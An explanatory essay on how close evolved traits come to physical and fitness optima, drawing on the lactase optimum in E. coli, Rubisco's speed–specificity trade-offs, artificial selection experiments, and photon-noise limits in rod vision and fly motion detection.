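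In 2012, Shoval and colleagues expressed this reasoning geometrically. They represented each organism as a point whose coordinates are its trait values, and assumed that performance at each task falls with distance from one ideal point, the archetype for that task. According to *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis*, they argued that the best compromises are weighted averages of the archetypes. With two tasks, these averages form a straight line between the two archetypes, because moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the organism closer to both archetypes and improves its performance at both tasks. With three tasks, the same argument gives a triangle.

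Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013) relaxed the assumption about distance in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*. With more general performance functions, they still found simple shapes with mildly curved edges, except when performance was far more sensitive to change in some directions than in others.

Biologists can use the theory to infer the tasks from the shape of the data. In *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, Szekely, Korem and colleagues (2015) plotted body mass against lifespan for 2,105 species of warm-blooded animals. The points roughly filled a triangle, with bats, shrews and whales near its corners. Under the theory, each corner represents a specialised way of life, and the species in the middle are generalists.

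A triangle is weaker evidence than it looks, because related species resemble each other. In 2013, the ecologist Pim Edelaar objected that Shoval and colleagues had treated species as independent data points in their tests, which inflates statistical significance. They replied with tests designed to remove this problem and reported that their results remained significant. In 2021, Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang tried the group's later software on real and simulated data that involved no optimisation, and it very often reported a Pareto front. They blamed shared ancestry and analysts' freedom to choose settings.

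The hundreds of long-lived species in the bat corner may reflect only a few evolutionary changes, because all bats descend from one ancestral bat. The method is also somewhat circular. *ParTIpy*, a paper on newer software of this kind, makes clear that the analysis assumes evolution has driven traits to the front and uses this assumption to infer the tasks. A good fit can suggest which tasks to study, but it can't show that the organisms perform them as well as possible.

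### Bacteria that evolved to a predicted optimum

A stronger test is to predict an optimum first and then let a population evolve. Erez Dekel and Uri Alon did this in 2005 with the lactose-digesting proteins of *E. coli*. They asked how much of these proteins a cell should make, whereas earlier experiments had compared lactases of different activity.

The researchers measured separately how much making the proteins slowed growth and how much the proteins helped cells grow on lactose. For the first measurement, they grew bacteria without lactose and added IPTG, a chemical that switches on production of the proteins. The cells grew more slowly because they were making proteins that did nothing useful. For the second, the researchers supplied increasing amounts of lactose and recorded how much faster the cells grew.

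*Intrinsic adaptive value and early fate of gene duplication* gives equations and fitted values based on these measurements. Let x be the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre (mM), and y the amount of lactase, where 1 is the level in a normal cell with the gene fully switched on. Growth relative to a cell with no lactose and no lactase is

g = 1 + 0.17 × y × x / (0.40 + x) − 0.036 × y / (1.80 − y)

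The middle term is the benefit, which rises in proportion to the amount of protein. The last term is the cost. It rises faster and faster, because each additional molecule takes resources from a cell that has less to spare. At y = 1 the cost is 4.5% of growth. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives the best amount:

y* = 1.80 − √(0.381 × (0.40 + x) / x)

| Lactose (mM) | Best amount of lactase (% of full normal level) |
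|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 97 |
| 1 | 107 |
| 5 | 116 |

Dekel and Alon then kept populations at fixed lactose concentrations for hundreds of generations. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* reports that the bacteria reached the predicted levels within 300 to 500 generations at several concentrations between 0.1 and 5 mM. Without lactose, they lost the activity completely.

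The equation shows why evolution could be so quick. A cell with the best amount of lactase grows about 1.4% faster at 0.1 mM, and about 0.4% faster at 5 mM, than one that makes the full normal amount. Both advantages are far above the drift threshold in a large bacterial population.

Here selection reached a fitness maximum that had been predicted in advance, but this maximum is not a physical limit. A cell could physically make twice as much lactase and split lactose faster, but making the extra protein would reduce growth more than the faster splitting would increase it. Other proteins follow the same pattern. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* describes experiments in which *E. coli* grew fastest at its natural level of ATPase, an enzyme involved in the cell's energy supply.

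In their experiment, Dekel and Alon could subtract the cost from the benefit because they could express both as changes in growth rate. Bialek's example of night vision has no such common unit. Human eyes may be as close to their fitness maximum as the bacteria were, but no one can yet calculate where that maximum lies.

### Rubisco's competing demands

Rubisco is the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar, the step by which most carbon enters living things. It is slow for such an important enzyme. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (De Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) reports a median speed of 7 reactions per second, compared with roughly 20 to 80 for other central enzymes. Rubisco also reacts with oxygen, and plants lose energy and carbon processing the product. Oxygen can account for a quarter of Rubisco's reactions in land plants, and the resulting losses can cut productivity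 by up to half, according to *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021).

An improvement should therefore have a large effect on fitness, so weak selection is an unlikely explanation for Rubisco's poor performance. In 2006, Guillaume Tcherkez and colleagues proposed that the enzyme faces conflicting demands. Three quantities matter:

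- Speed is the number of reactions per second when carbon dioxide is plentiful.
- Affinity describes how well the enzyme works when carbon dioxide is scarce. Biochemists measure it by K, the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its full speed, so a low K means high affinity.
- Specificity is the enzyme's preference for carbon dioxide over oxygen.

The proposal was that a Rubisco can be fast or specific but not both. Savir, Noor and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-species analysis traces adaptation of Rubisco towards optimality*, tested this kind of trade-off with 28 Rubiscos from 27 species. On logarithmic scales, the enzymes lay close to a single line, which accounted for 91% of the variation. In the fitted relations, which excluded two bacterial enzymes of a different type, K rose with the square of speed, and specificity fell in inverse proportion to the square root of speed. Doubling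 the speed therefore went with a fourfold higher K and about 30% less specificity.

This relation leads to a simple optimum. Ignoring oxygen, an enzyme with speed v at carbon dioxide concentration c fixes carbon at the rate

f = v / (1 + K/c), with K = 1.3v²

Here c and K are in micromoles per litre (µM). A slow enzyme leaves plentiful carbon dioxide unused, and a fast one works far below its full speed because it binds carbon dioxide weakly. The rate is highest when K equals c, so the best speed is about 2.7 reactions per second when c is 10 µM and 13.6 when c is 250 µM. Oxygen changes these values only slightly.

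Most plants, including wheat and rice, are C3 plants, which have no way to concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco. Their Rubiscos had the speeds that the formula gives for 5 to 15 µM carbon dioxide, close to the estimated level in their leaves. Cyanobacteria do concentrate carbon dioxide, and their Rubiscos were suited to about 240 µM. Savir and colleagues calculated that a cyanobacterial Rubisco would reach only 32% of the best possible rate under the conditions inside a C3 plant.

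The agreement is weaker evidence about small differences between enzymes, because the optimum is broad. An enzyme twice as fast or half as fast as the best one would still reach 80% of the maximum rate. Savir and colleagues also acknowledged that the carbon dioxide levels were rough estimates. The data support an approximate match between enzyme and environment, but they can't show that each species has the best Rubisco for its own cells.

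#### More species and shared ancestry

The apparent trade-offs weakened when researchers collected more data. The original arguments rested on about 20 Rubiscos, whereas Flamholz (2019), in *Revisiting tradeoffs between rubisco kinetic parameters*, summarises an analysis of about 300. In the larger collection, speed accounted for only 31% of the variation in specificity and 23% of the variation in K. In the sample of Savir and colleagues, the correlation between speed and K was 0.95, which means speed accounted for about 90% of the variation. Some groups do not follow the pattern at all. *Large variation in the Rubisco kinetics of diatoms* found that adding diatoms, a group of microscopic algae, to data on plants and other algae reduced the share of variation explained from 36% to about 1%.

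Flamholz nevertheless argues that chemistry constrains the enzyme tightly. Most enzymes vary 5- to 10-fold in speed, whereas Rubiscos varied less than twofold, and their specificity varied by only about 30%. But Rubiscos may instead resemble each other because they inherited similar sequences and have changed little since.

Bouvier and colleagues examined whether shared ancestry could produce the correlation between Rubisco's speed and its specificity. Suppose one ancestral plant happened to have a fast Rubisco with low specificity, and another a slow one with high specificity. If each left 50 similar descendants, a graph of the 100 species would show a strong correlation, but it would rest on a single difference between two ancestors. Statistical methods can correct for this by using the species' family tree.

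After this correction, the link between speed and specificity among 137 flowering plants explained 8% of the variation, and among C3 plants alone it was not significant. The link between speed and K was stronger, explaining 31%. Across all photosynthetic organisms, the family tree explained 56% of the variation in the enzyme's properties, while all the trade-offs together explained 8%. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that ancestry had limited Rubisco more than chemistry had.

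Tcherkez and Farquhar disagreed in *Rubisco catalytic adaptation is mostly driven by photosynthetic conditions* (2021). They attributed the apparent effect of ancestry mostly to computational artefacts, the use of nearly identical sister species, and similar properties that had evolved independently. In their view, local concentrations of carbon dioxide and oxygen matter more. Bouvier's group answered these criticisms point by point in *Response to Tcherkez and Farquhar* (2023) and stood by its conclusion.

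Part of this dispute comes from what "phylogenetic constraint" includes. Bouvier and colleagues count stabilising selection, which removes departures from a favoured value, among its possible causes. Related plants often live in similar conditions, so if a chemical trade-off made the same Rubisco best for all of them, the family tree would still explain much of the variation. Correlations between living species can't fully separate a lack of useful mutations from selection against change.

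#### Evidence from mutants

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by making Rubiscos not found in nature. Prywes, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape*, tested 8,760 of the 8,835 possible single amino-acid changes in a bacterial Rubisco. They put each mutant into *E. coli* cells that needed a working Rubisco to grow, and compared growth at several concentrations of carbon dioxide.

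About 72% of the mutations were harmful. Fewer than 0.14% seemed to improve growth, and none of the 11 that the team measured directly made the enzyme faster. A few mutations improved affinity about threefold. The researchers could purify and confirm two of these, and both reduced speed roughly in proportion to the gain in affinity without changing specificity. This supports a trade-off between speed and affinity, but not the original one between speed and specificity.

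Results with tobacco Rubisco are harder to reconcile with a strict limit. McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, used a machine-learning model of protein structure to choose sites for mutation, then selected the best mutants in bacteria. One amino-acid change raised speed from 3.5 to 4.5 reactions per second and lowered K in air by 11%, without changing specificity. Together, the higher speed and lower K raised the enzyme's efficiency at low carbon dioxide by 43%.

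The mutant is better in two respects and no worse in the third, so the ordinary tobacco enzyme is not on the Pareto front for these three properties. The ordinary enzyme could still maximize fitness if the mutation harms something else. McDonald and colleagues suggest that plants with the mutant might make less Rubisco or keep less of it active. They showed that the mutant assembles in leaves, and their model predicts faster photosynthesis, but they have not yet grown stable tobacco plants that depend on it. *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation* had earlier pointed to another possible conflict, between an enzyme's activity and its stability.

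Rubisco in flowering plants also still seems to be improving. In *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, Bouvier, Emms and Kelly (2024) found that C3 plants whose main Rubisco protein had changed most since their common ancestor tended to have faster, more specific enzymes. The estimated average speed rose from 2.6 to 3.4 reactions per second over about 160 million years. The trend explained only about 5% of the variation in speed, so it is weak evidence about any one species. But if plant Rubiscos had already reached the front, speed and specificity should not have risen together.

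A very fast Rubisco still seems unlikely. De Pins and colleagues measured more than 250 variants, mostly from bacteria, and found no natural one that exceeded about 30 reactions per second at 30 °C. The faster ones mostly came from organisms that live with little oxygen or concentrate carbon dioxide, as expected if there is a trade-off between speed and affinity. Most plausibly, natural Rubiscos lie near the limit set by this trade-off, some of them measurably below it, and even at that limit Rubisco is much slower than many other enzymes.

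### Selecting one trait on purpose

Breeders and experimenters can select for a single objective by choosing parents based on one trait alone. If the trait then moves far beyond its natural range, the population had enough genetic variation for the change, and something else had been limiting the trait. If survival or fertility also fell, that would suggest the trait conflicts with other tasks.

In 1996 the geneticist Ken Weber reported an experiment in which he selected two large populations of fruit flies for flight in a wind tunnel, breeding on average from the fastest 4.5%. Over 100 generations their apparent flying speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres per second, and it was still rising slowly at the end. This 85-fold increase overstates the change in flying ability, since ordinary fruit flies can fly much faster than 2 centimetres per second. Much of the increase probably came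 from a greater readiness to keep flying into the wind. In competition with unselected flies, the selected ones showed little or no loss of fitness.

Researchers at the University of Illinois have been selecting maize for even longer. In 1896, they began breeding separate lines for high and low oil content from a variety whose kernels contained about 5% oil. After roughly a century, the high-oil line had reached about 20%, far outside the range of the original plants. The low-oil line fell so close to zero that the researchers stopped selecting it. High-oil kernels have large embryos and less starch, and the plants yield less grain than ordinary maize. Maize was thus capable of making more oil, but its oil content had been low because kernels have other functions.

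Racehorses have responded to selection much less than maize. Mark Denny reported in 2008 that winning speeds in the three main American races for three-year-olds had levelled off by the 1970s. Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson analysed more than 600,000 British race times in 2015 and found that horses were still getting faster, particularly over short distances, though changes in training and riding may explain part of this. Either way, the gains are a few per cent, whereas the oil content of maize has multiplied, possibly because the ancestors of horses had already evolved to outrun predators and few easy improvements in speed remained. Thoroughbreds are also a poor test of selection for a single objective, because they descend from few founders and breeders care about stamina, soundness and early maturity as well as speed.

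In fruit flies, the cost of selection depends heavily on the trait. *Effective but Costly, Evolved Mechanisms of Defense against a Virulent Opportunistic Pathogen* describes flies selected for surviving a bacterial infection. By the ninth generation, 54% of their eggs hatched, compared with 78% in control flies, and uninfected females died younger. In contrast, Trotta, Calboli and colleagues (2007) selected four populations for smaller wings or for fewer or smaller wing cells. In *Fitness variation in response to artificial selection for reduced cell area*, they found no accompanying change in survival to adulthood or development time.

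A trait with no apparent disadvantage in the laboratory may still have one in the wild. *The evolutionary costs of immunological maintenance and deployment* found that resistance to a different bacterium could limit reproduction when food was scarce. With unlimited yeast, flies could probably evolve more resistance without laying fewer eggs, at least for a while. Weber's flies competed in bottles, where they had no predators to avoid and little distance to cover. His result rules out a large built-in disadvantage to better wind-tunnel performance, but it provides little evidence about whether such flies would do well in an orchard.

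### When the objective changes

Wild populations often seem to have room to improve. *Evolution drives many plants and animals to be bigger, faster* (2011) reports a review by Joel Kingsolver and Sarah Diamond of nearly 150 estimates of natural selection, covering more than 100 species. Larger individuals and those that bred or bloomed earlier usually did better. Medium-sized individuals seldom did best, which is puzzling if species are already well adapted.

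One of the three explanations Kingsolver and Diamond considered is that a trait that helps in one way may do harm in another. Bright colours on male guppies, for example, attract both mates and predators. Another is that selection may act in opposite directions on two traits that share genes. A flying insect might benefit from larger wings and a smaller body, but it can't evolve both if the genes that enlarge wings also enlarge bodies. They found that such genetic links often limited the evolution of body size, but not of timing, shape or colour.

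Their remaining explanation is that the best trait differs from year to year. Among Darwin's finches, large beaks are an advantage when large seeds are abundant, and smaller beaks when small seeds are. Because population growth compounds, a type's long-term success depends on the product of its yearly growth factors, not their average. Suppose a large-beaked type multiplies by 1.4 in large-seed years and 0.8 in small-seed years, while an intermediate type multiplies by 1.08 every year. The large-beaked type has the higher average, 1.10, but after 20 alternating years it has grown 3.1-fold and the intermediate type 4.7-fold. Fluctuation can therefore favour a beak that is not the best in any single year.

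The speed of the change also matters. Dekel and Alon's bacteria needed 300 to 500 generations to reach a new optimum, so evolution could not track lactose that came and went every few hours. Individual bacteria can, because they raise or lower their lactase production in response. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* models this by replacing the fixed amount of protein in the growth equation with an amount that depends on the lactose concentration. Selection then acts on the whole response, and a cell that makes the ideal amount of protein at 5 mM lactose can still lose to one that responds better across the concentrations they usually meet.

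Rubisco has faced a much slower change. It arose about three billion years ago or earlier, when the air held far more carbon dioxide than today and hardly any oxygen. *Biochemical characterization of predicted Precambrian RuBisCO* notes that even much later, in the Proterozoic eon, the atmosphere would have given no advantage to an enzyme that distinguished better between the two gases. That advantage appeared only as photosynthesis added oxygen to the air. In flowering plants, the main Rubisco protein has since changed by about one amino acid every 7 million years. At that pace, the enzyme could lag well behind atmospheric changes that take only a few million years.

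## Limits set by noise and limits set by materials

Even strong, steady selection for a single task can improve a trait only as far as its parts allow. A tendon snaps at a tension that depends on the strength of collagen, so it is materials-limited. A steel cable of the same thickness would hold more. An eye working by starlight is noise-limited because the light arrives irregularly, and no detector could change that.

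The third condition is that a trait comes close to its physical limit when it is limited by noise rather than by materials. A trait that lacks the best material falls short by definition, because the physical limit allows any material, so only the claim about noise-limited traits is informative.

### Why counting random events leaves an error

Suppose a lamp sends N photons on average to a detector during a flash. Divide the flash into instants so short that each brings either one photon or none, with a small chance p of bringing one. In a single instant, the variance of the count (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p. Photons from an ordinary lamp arrive independently, so the variances of all the instants add up, and their total is N. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which gives the same relative error as for an insect's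 eye at dusk:

√N / N = 1/√N

Physicists call this irregularity photon shot noise. The calculation includes no properties of the detector, so the result is the same for detectors made of silicon or protein.

A detector that registers a fraction q of the photons has a relative error of 1/√(qN). If it misses three quarters of them, its error is only twice the minimum, but it needs four times as much light as a perfect detector to reach the same accuracy. A noise-limited trait therefore seems closer to its limit when researchers compare errors than when they compare amounts of light.

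### Single photons in the eye

Human vision in dim light relies on about 100 million cells called rods. In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne showed brief blue-green flashes to people whose eyes had adapted to darkness. According to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, the observers saw 60% of flashes that delivered between 48 and 148 photons to the front of the eye. Much of this light never reached the rods' pigment. *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly* puts the upper limit on the number of photons the rods absorbed at 5 to 14. These photons fell on about 500 rods. If the rods absorbed seven photons, the chance that any rod caught two was about 4%, so single rods must have responded to single photons.

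Hecht's group also had an argument that did not depend on estimating the losses. The number of absorbed photons varies randomly from flash to flash. If the rods absorb a photons on average, and an observer sees a flash only when they absorb at least θ, the chance of seeing it is

P = Σ e^(−a) aⁿ / n!, summed over all n ≥ θ

The threshold θ determines how sharply the chance of seeing a flash rises with its brightness. The table starts from a flash that the observer sees 55% of the time.

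| Brightness | Chance of seeing it if θ = 2 | Chance of seeing it if θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 24% | 8% |
| Same | 55% | 55% |
| Double | 88% | 98% |

Rieke and Baylor (1998) recount in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* that the observers' results matched thresholds of 5 to 7 photons. A similar experiment in 1946 gave a threshold of two, but its observers more often reported flashes that had not occurred.

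Baylor, Lamb and Yau (1979) measured the response directly in *Responses of retinal rods to single photons*. They drew the light-sensitive end of a toad rod into a glass electrode and recorded the current through it. Dim flashes of fixed brightness often produced no response. When a single photon triggered a response, the current changed by about 1 picoampere, or 5% of the current that flows in darkness, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 picoamperes. About half of the absorbed photons triggered a response. For mammals, Rieke and Baylor estimate that at least a quarter of the photons that reach the retina produce a response in a rod.

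#### Can a person see one photon?

A rod cell can respond to a photon that the person never notices. *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) used a light source that emits photons in pairs. The researchers sent one photon of each pair towards a volunteer's eye and used the other to confirm that a pair had been emitted. The volunteer then chose which of two moments had contained the photon. Three volunteers chose correctly in 51.6% of 2,420 single-photon trials, and in 60% of the trials where they felt confident.

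Tinsley and colleagues estimated that the photon produced a signal in the retina in only about 6% of these trials. Even a volunteer who noticed every signal and guessed on the other trials would score only 53%. The score was bound to be low, but 51.6% is also hard to distinguish from chance (P = 0.05).

Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, dispute the result. They report that volunteers did no better than chance in an ongoing, near-identical experiment with more trials. In their main study, five people had to detect a dim flash in darkness and to judge which of two dim flashes was brighter. If the brain received every photon signal, people would need a smaller difference in light to detect a flash in darkness than to tell two flashes apart, because a brighter reference flash brings more shot noise.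 The volunteers showed the opposite pattern. This may be because, in recordings from monkey retinas, one of the main pathways to the brain passed on a signal only when two or more photon responses coincided within a pool of about 2,000 rods.

The volunteers came close to the theoretical limit when comparing flashes but were far from it when detecting them. Even the limit for comparing flashes doesn't count the light lost in the eye against the volunteers, since it depends on the number of pigment molecules that light activates.

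A perfect photon counter at the front of the eye would detect 60% of flashes that contained 0.92 photons on average, so Hecht's observers needed roughly 50 to 160 times as much light as a perfect counter would. People who accept more false alarms can detect flashes at least three times dimmer, but the gap is still large. Human night vision as a whole isn't close to the physical limit for detecting a flash, even though single rods are impressive photon counters.

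### Why noise-limited traits might come closer

Three premises support the idea that noise-limited traits should come closer to their limits than other traits. The noise limit does not depend on strong or exotic materials, cells already have molecular amplifiers, and an organism can improve gradually by adding detectors or averaging for longer.

#### The role of materials

Shot noise sets the same limit for every detector, but how close a detector comes to that limit depends on its materials. Rieke and Baylor compared a rod cell with two artificial detectors from the 1990s.

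| Detector | Photons detected | False events per second | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 25% | 0.012 | 3–4 |
| Photomultiplier tube | 25% | 5–10 | over 100 million |
| Pixel of a camera chip | 75% | 1 | about 60 |

The rod had the fewest false events, but it was also by far the smallest detector. Per unit area, the photomultiplier had at least 30,000 times fewer false events than the rod. Engineers have since built detectors from superconducting nanowires that register more than 90% of photons with very few false events. These work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, so no animal could use them.

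False events in rods come mostly from rhodopsin, the pigment that absorbs light. Heat occasionally activates a rhodopsin molecule just as a photon would. A given molecule is activated this way only about once in 300 years, but a mammalian rod contains about 100 million rhodopsin molecules. The light-absorbing part of rhodopsin is about 1,000 times less stable in detergent than in the intact pigment. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* estimates that without the protein's stabilising effect, each rod would produce at least six false events per second, enough to disable night vision.

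Photon counting therefore depends on an unusual substance, rhodopsin. But rhodopsin is a protein, so mutations can change it one amino acid at a time, and selection can keep the versions with fewer false activations. *Convergent mechanism underlying the acquisition of vertebrate scotopic vision* provides evidence that this happened more than once. Frogs and nocturnal geckos have unusual rods that contain a cone pigment, which is normally used for daylight vision. These pigments evolved a low rate of false activation independently of rhodopsin.

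#### Amplifiers and their noise

A photon of visible light carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, too little to drive a nerve signal directly. The rod amplifies it chemically:

1. One active rhodopsin molecule switches on at least 1,000 copies of a second protein within a second.
2. Each copy switches on an enzyme molecule that destroys at least 50 molecules of a chemical messenger.
3. The messenger had been holding channels in the cell membrane open, and several hundred of them close.
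4. At least a million ions that would have entered the cell stay outside.

Animals use related chains of proteins to detect odours and hormones, so the rod did not need an entirely new kind of amplifier. A photoreceptor can also be this sensitive without being a typical rod. *A Cambrian origin for vertebrate rods* describes lamprey photoreceptors that are shaped like cone cells. A single photon produces about 2.6% of their maximum response, which is within the range of rods in other vertebrates.

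Amplification also magnifies random events inside the cell. If rhodopsin switched off in a single random step, some responses would last far longer than others, and their standard deviation would equal their mean. In mammalian rods, the standard deviation is only about 0.3 of the mean. A shutdown in k equal random steps would reduce the ratio of standard deviation to mean to 1/√k, so this mechanism alone would need about 11 steps to produce a ratio of 0.3. Rods shut rhodopsin down in stages, and a feedback loop involving calcium makes the responses more uniform.

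Pooling many rods creates another problem, because their false events add up. At the rates measured in primates and other mammals, 1,000 rods produce about two or three false events in 0.3 seconds, the duration of one photon response. Amplification is therefore not enough, and the retina also discards weak signals. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) describes one connection that removes up to 90% of the single-photon signals that reach it. In a model of this connection, false alarms fell more than 30-fold, but a flash had to be about 40% brighter for an observer to choose correctly 75% of the time. The signal also arrived later.

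#### Gradual improvement and its price

If each of M detectors receives R photons per second and the eye averages for a time τ, the relative error is 1/√(MRτ). A 1% increase in the number of detectors or the averaging time reduces the error by about 0.5%. Selection can therefore reduce the error in small steps, but the returns diminish, since halving the error takes four times as many photons.

The light-sensitive end of a human rod is about 20 micrometres long and absorbs half of the blue-green light that passes along it. A rod twice as long would absorb three quarters, but it would also contain twice as much rhodopsin and produce more false events. Bocchero and Pahlberg (2023), in *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, found that rods from mice with half the normal amount of rhodopsin produced 0.006 false events per second instead of 0.013, and were about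 half as sensitive to light.

If false events were the only noise, the ratio of signal to noise in a rod of length L micrometres would be proportional to

(1 − 2^(−L/20)) / √L

This ratio is highest when the rod is about 36 micrometres long, but a 20-micrometre rod already reaches 94% of the maximum. The organism's own noise thus produces a broad optimum at lengths well below those needed to absorb all the light.

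Averaging for longer makes vision slower. Rods in dark-adapted human eyes can follow only about 3 flickers per second, whereas cones in bright light can follow 50 to 60. Rods also use energy even in darkness, because sodium flows into them and they have to pump it out. The enzyme that relays the light signal is slightly active in darkness too. This activity adds noise but helps the rod recover faster after a photon, so reducing the noise might make the rod slower.

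Larger eyes collect more light, but this does not necessarily bring them closer to the physical limit. Doubling the pupil's width lets in four times as many photons, which halves both the smallest possible error and the actual error. Bialek describes a camera that has the same optical blur as a fly's eye but receives a nearly noiseless image because it is much bigger. An animal with a larger eye may see better at night than a smaller animal and still waste the same share of the available light.

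### Muscle and photosynthesis

Muscle is a common example of a materials-limited trait. Vertebrate muscle delivers at most a few hundred watts per kilogram, and animals turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use during exercise into mechanical work. Electric car motors deliver several thousand watts per kilogram at efficiencies above 90%. In 2025 the British company YASA reported that a prototype motor briefly reached 59,000 watts per kilogram.

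A motor gets its force from magnetic fields in steel, created partly by strong currents in copper windings. Muscle gets its force from protein filaments that pull on one another, and each molecular link contributes only a few piconewtons. Differences in materials therefore plausibly explain part of the gap in peak power. But the figures for motors leave out the battery, and fat stores more than 30 times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium-ion cell. Muscle therefore compares much better with a motor for crossing an ocean on carried fuel, as migrating birds do, than it does on peak power. Muscle also grows and repairs itself.

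Photosynthesis also looks inefficient next to solar panels. Crops typically store about 1% or less of the sunlight they receive over a year as plant material. The theoretical maximum is estimated at about 4.6% for C3 plants such as wheat, and about 6% for plants such as maize that concentrate carbon dioxide in their leaves. Commercial solar panels convert 20 to 25% of sunlight into electricity, and by 2025 laboratory cells that combined silicon with another light-absorbing material had reached nearly 35%. The comparison is biased towards the panels, because converting electricity into a storable fuel loses more energy, and panels, unlike plants, can't reproduce themselves.

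Materials explain only part of the plant's shortfall. Under good conditions, nearly every photon that the leaf's pigments absorb moves an electron. Large losses come from the half of the sun's energy that lies outside the range plants can use, and from the later chemistry, including Rubisco's reaction with oxygen. In full sun, leaves also absorb more light than this chemistry can process, though absorbing the surplus may help the plant by shading its competitors. Photosynthesis is therefore limited both by materials and by conflicting objectives like those that affect Rubisco and finch beaks.

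### What organisms cannot make or assemble

DNA specifies the sequences of RNA and proteins. An organism must make every other substance with the help of those molecules or take it from its surroundings. Its chemistry also has to work in or near water and at temperatures its cells can survive, which rules out many industrial methods. Iron smelting, for example, takes more than 1,000 °C. Even an animal that could produce iron wire would have to protect it from corrosion in its salty body fluids.

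Assembly further restricts a body's design, because the body has to keep working while it grows. Unlike a machine, which can stay switched off until the last part is in place, an embryo can't stop its metabolism. Many engineering designs also conflict with the need to supply living tissue. For example, a large wheel of living tissue could not turn freely on its axle while blood vessels and nerves connected it to the body.

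Materials limit how fast nerves carry signals. The salty fluid inside a nerve fibre conducts electricity tens of millions of times less well than copper, so a voltage change fades within millimetres unless the membrane renews it along the way. Vertebrates speed up their signals by wrapping fibres in myelin, a fatty insulating layer. A myelinated fibre about 0.02 millimetres thick can carry impulses at around 100 metres per second. The squid's giant nerve fibre, which has no myelin, carries them at about 25 metres per second, even though it is about half a millimetre thick.

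The claim that organisms cannot make a particular material is often too strong. Cable bacteria, which live in mud, conduct electricity over centimetres through protein fibres that contain nickel. The best of these fibres conduct thousands of times worse than copper but thousands of times better than the fluid in a nerve. Limpet teeth, which are reinforced with fibres of an iron mineral, are stronger under tension than most steels. A group of organisms may therefore lack a material only because its ancestors never evolved the necessary chemistry.

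### Limits that are neither noise nor materials

Some bounds are set by neither noise nor materials. For example, diffraction in the insect eye is a geometric bound that more photons or a stronger lens material would not remove.

The rotary enzyme F1-ATPase approaches a thermodynamic bound. It is part of the machinery cells use to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy to most cellular processes. In reverse, it splits ATP and uses the energy to turn a central shaft 120 degrees for each ATP molecule. Under the second law of thermodynamics, it cannot do more work than the free energy the ATP releases.

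In 1998 Ryohei Yasuda and colleagues attached long protein filaments to the shaft and filmed them turning in water. From the drag on the filaments, they calculated a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres. The work per ATP is the torque multiplied by the angle in radians:

40 × 2π/3 ≈ 84 piconewton-nanometres

Splitting one ATP molecule under the conditions inside a cell releases about 90 piconewton-nanometres of energy, so the enzyme converts roughly 90% of the energy into work. It reaches this efficiency while turning slowly against a heavy load. Driving the same load faster would require more torque, and one ATP supplies almost no energy beyond what the enzyme already uses.

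Myosin, the motor protein in muscle, also runs on ATP. F1-ATPase shows that a protein motor can be almost perfectly efficient, so being made of protein can't be the whole reason muscle wastes so much energy. Muscle has to contract quickly, which makes it less efficient. Its low power per kilogram is better evidence of a limit set by materials than its low efficiency.

### Whether the available components can reach the bound

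A more useful third condition might be that the components available to the organism can reach the bound, whatever its kind. F1-ATPase meets this condition, as does the insect lens, which needs only a transparent material of the right shape. Nerves do not meet it if the standard is the speed of a signal in a cable. Rods meet it in part, because their proteins can register single photons but, at body temperature, have not matched the efficiency of the best cold detectors.

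*The Scales That Limit* (2019) defines an optimum as the best a trait can do at a given body size and within a given body plan, which is close to the constrained optimum. Deciding which components count as available is difficult. If a biologist concludes that a trait lacked the right components only because it fell short, the condition can never fail.

Laboratory tests of the components can provide independent evidence. Judging by the tobacco Rubisco mutant, a better enzyme was possible with the same building blocks, so a lack of suitable materials can't explain the ordinary enzyme's performance. Other species provide another test, although one lineage may be unable to evolve a component found in another. Cable bacteria make fibres that conduct better than the fluid in a nerve, but this doesn't establish that an animal could evolve such fibres, connect them to its nerve cells and benefit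 at each stage.

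## Two measured cases: motion vision in flies and chemical sensing in bacteria

The irregular arrival of photons or molecules limits how accurately an organism can sense its surroundings, but an organism can fall far short of that limit because its own parts add more noise. Researchers have found that a neuron in the fly's brain detects motion with an error two or three times the physical minimum. They have also found that the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists long thought was close to its limit, captures only about 1% of the available information in shallow chemical gradients.

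### Motion vision in the fly

H1, one of a small group of neurons at the output of the fly's visual system, responds when a large part of the scene moves. Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek recorded from H1 in blowflies while a pattern in front of the fly jumped by a small angle. Each jump produced a few extra electrical impulses, or spikes, within about 40 milliseconds, about as fast as flies react.

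The spikes varied between trials of the same jump, but larger jumps tended to produce more spikes, sooner and closer together. According to Bialek, a single response was enough to distinguish a jump of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75% of the time. H1's precision was therefore 0.12 degrees, about a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors in the eye.

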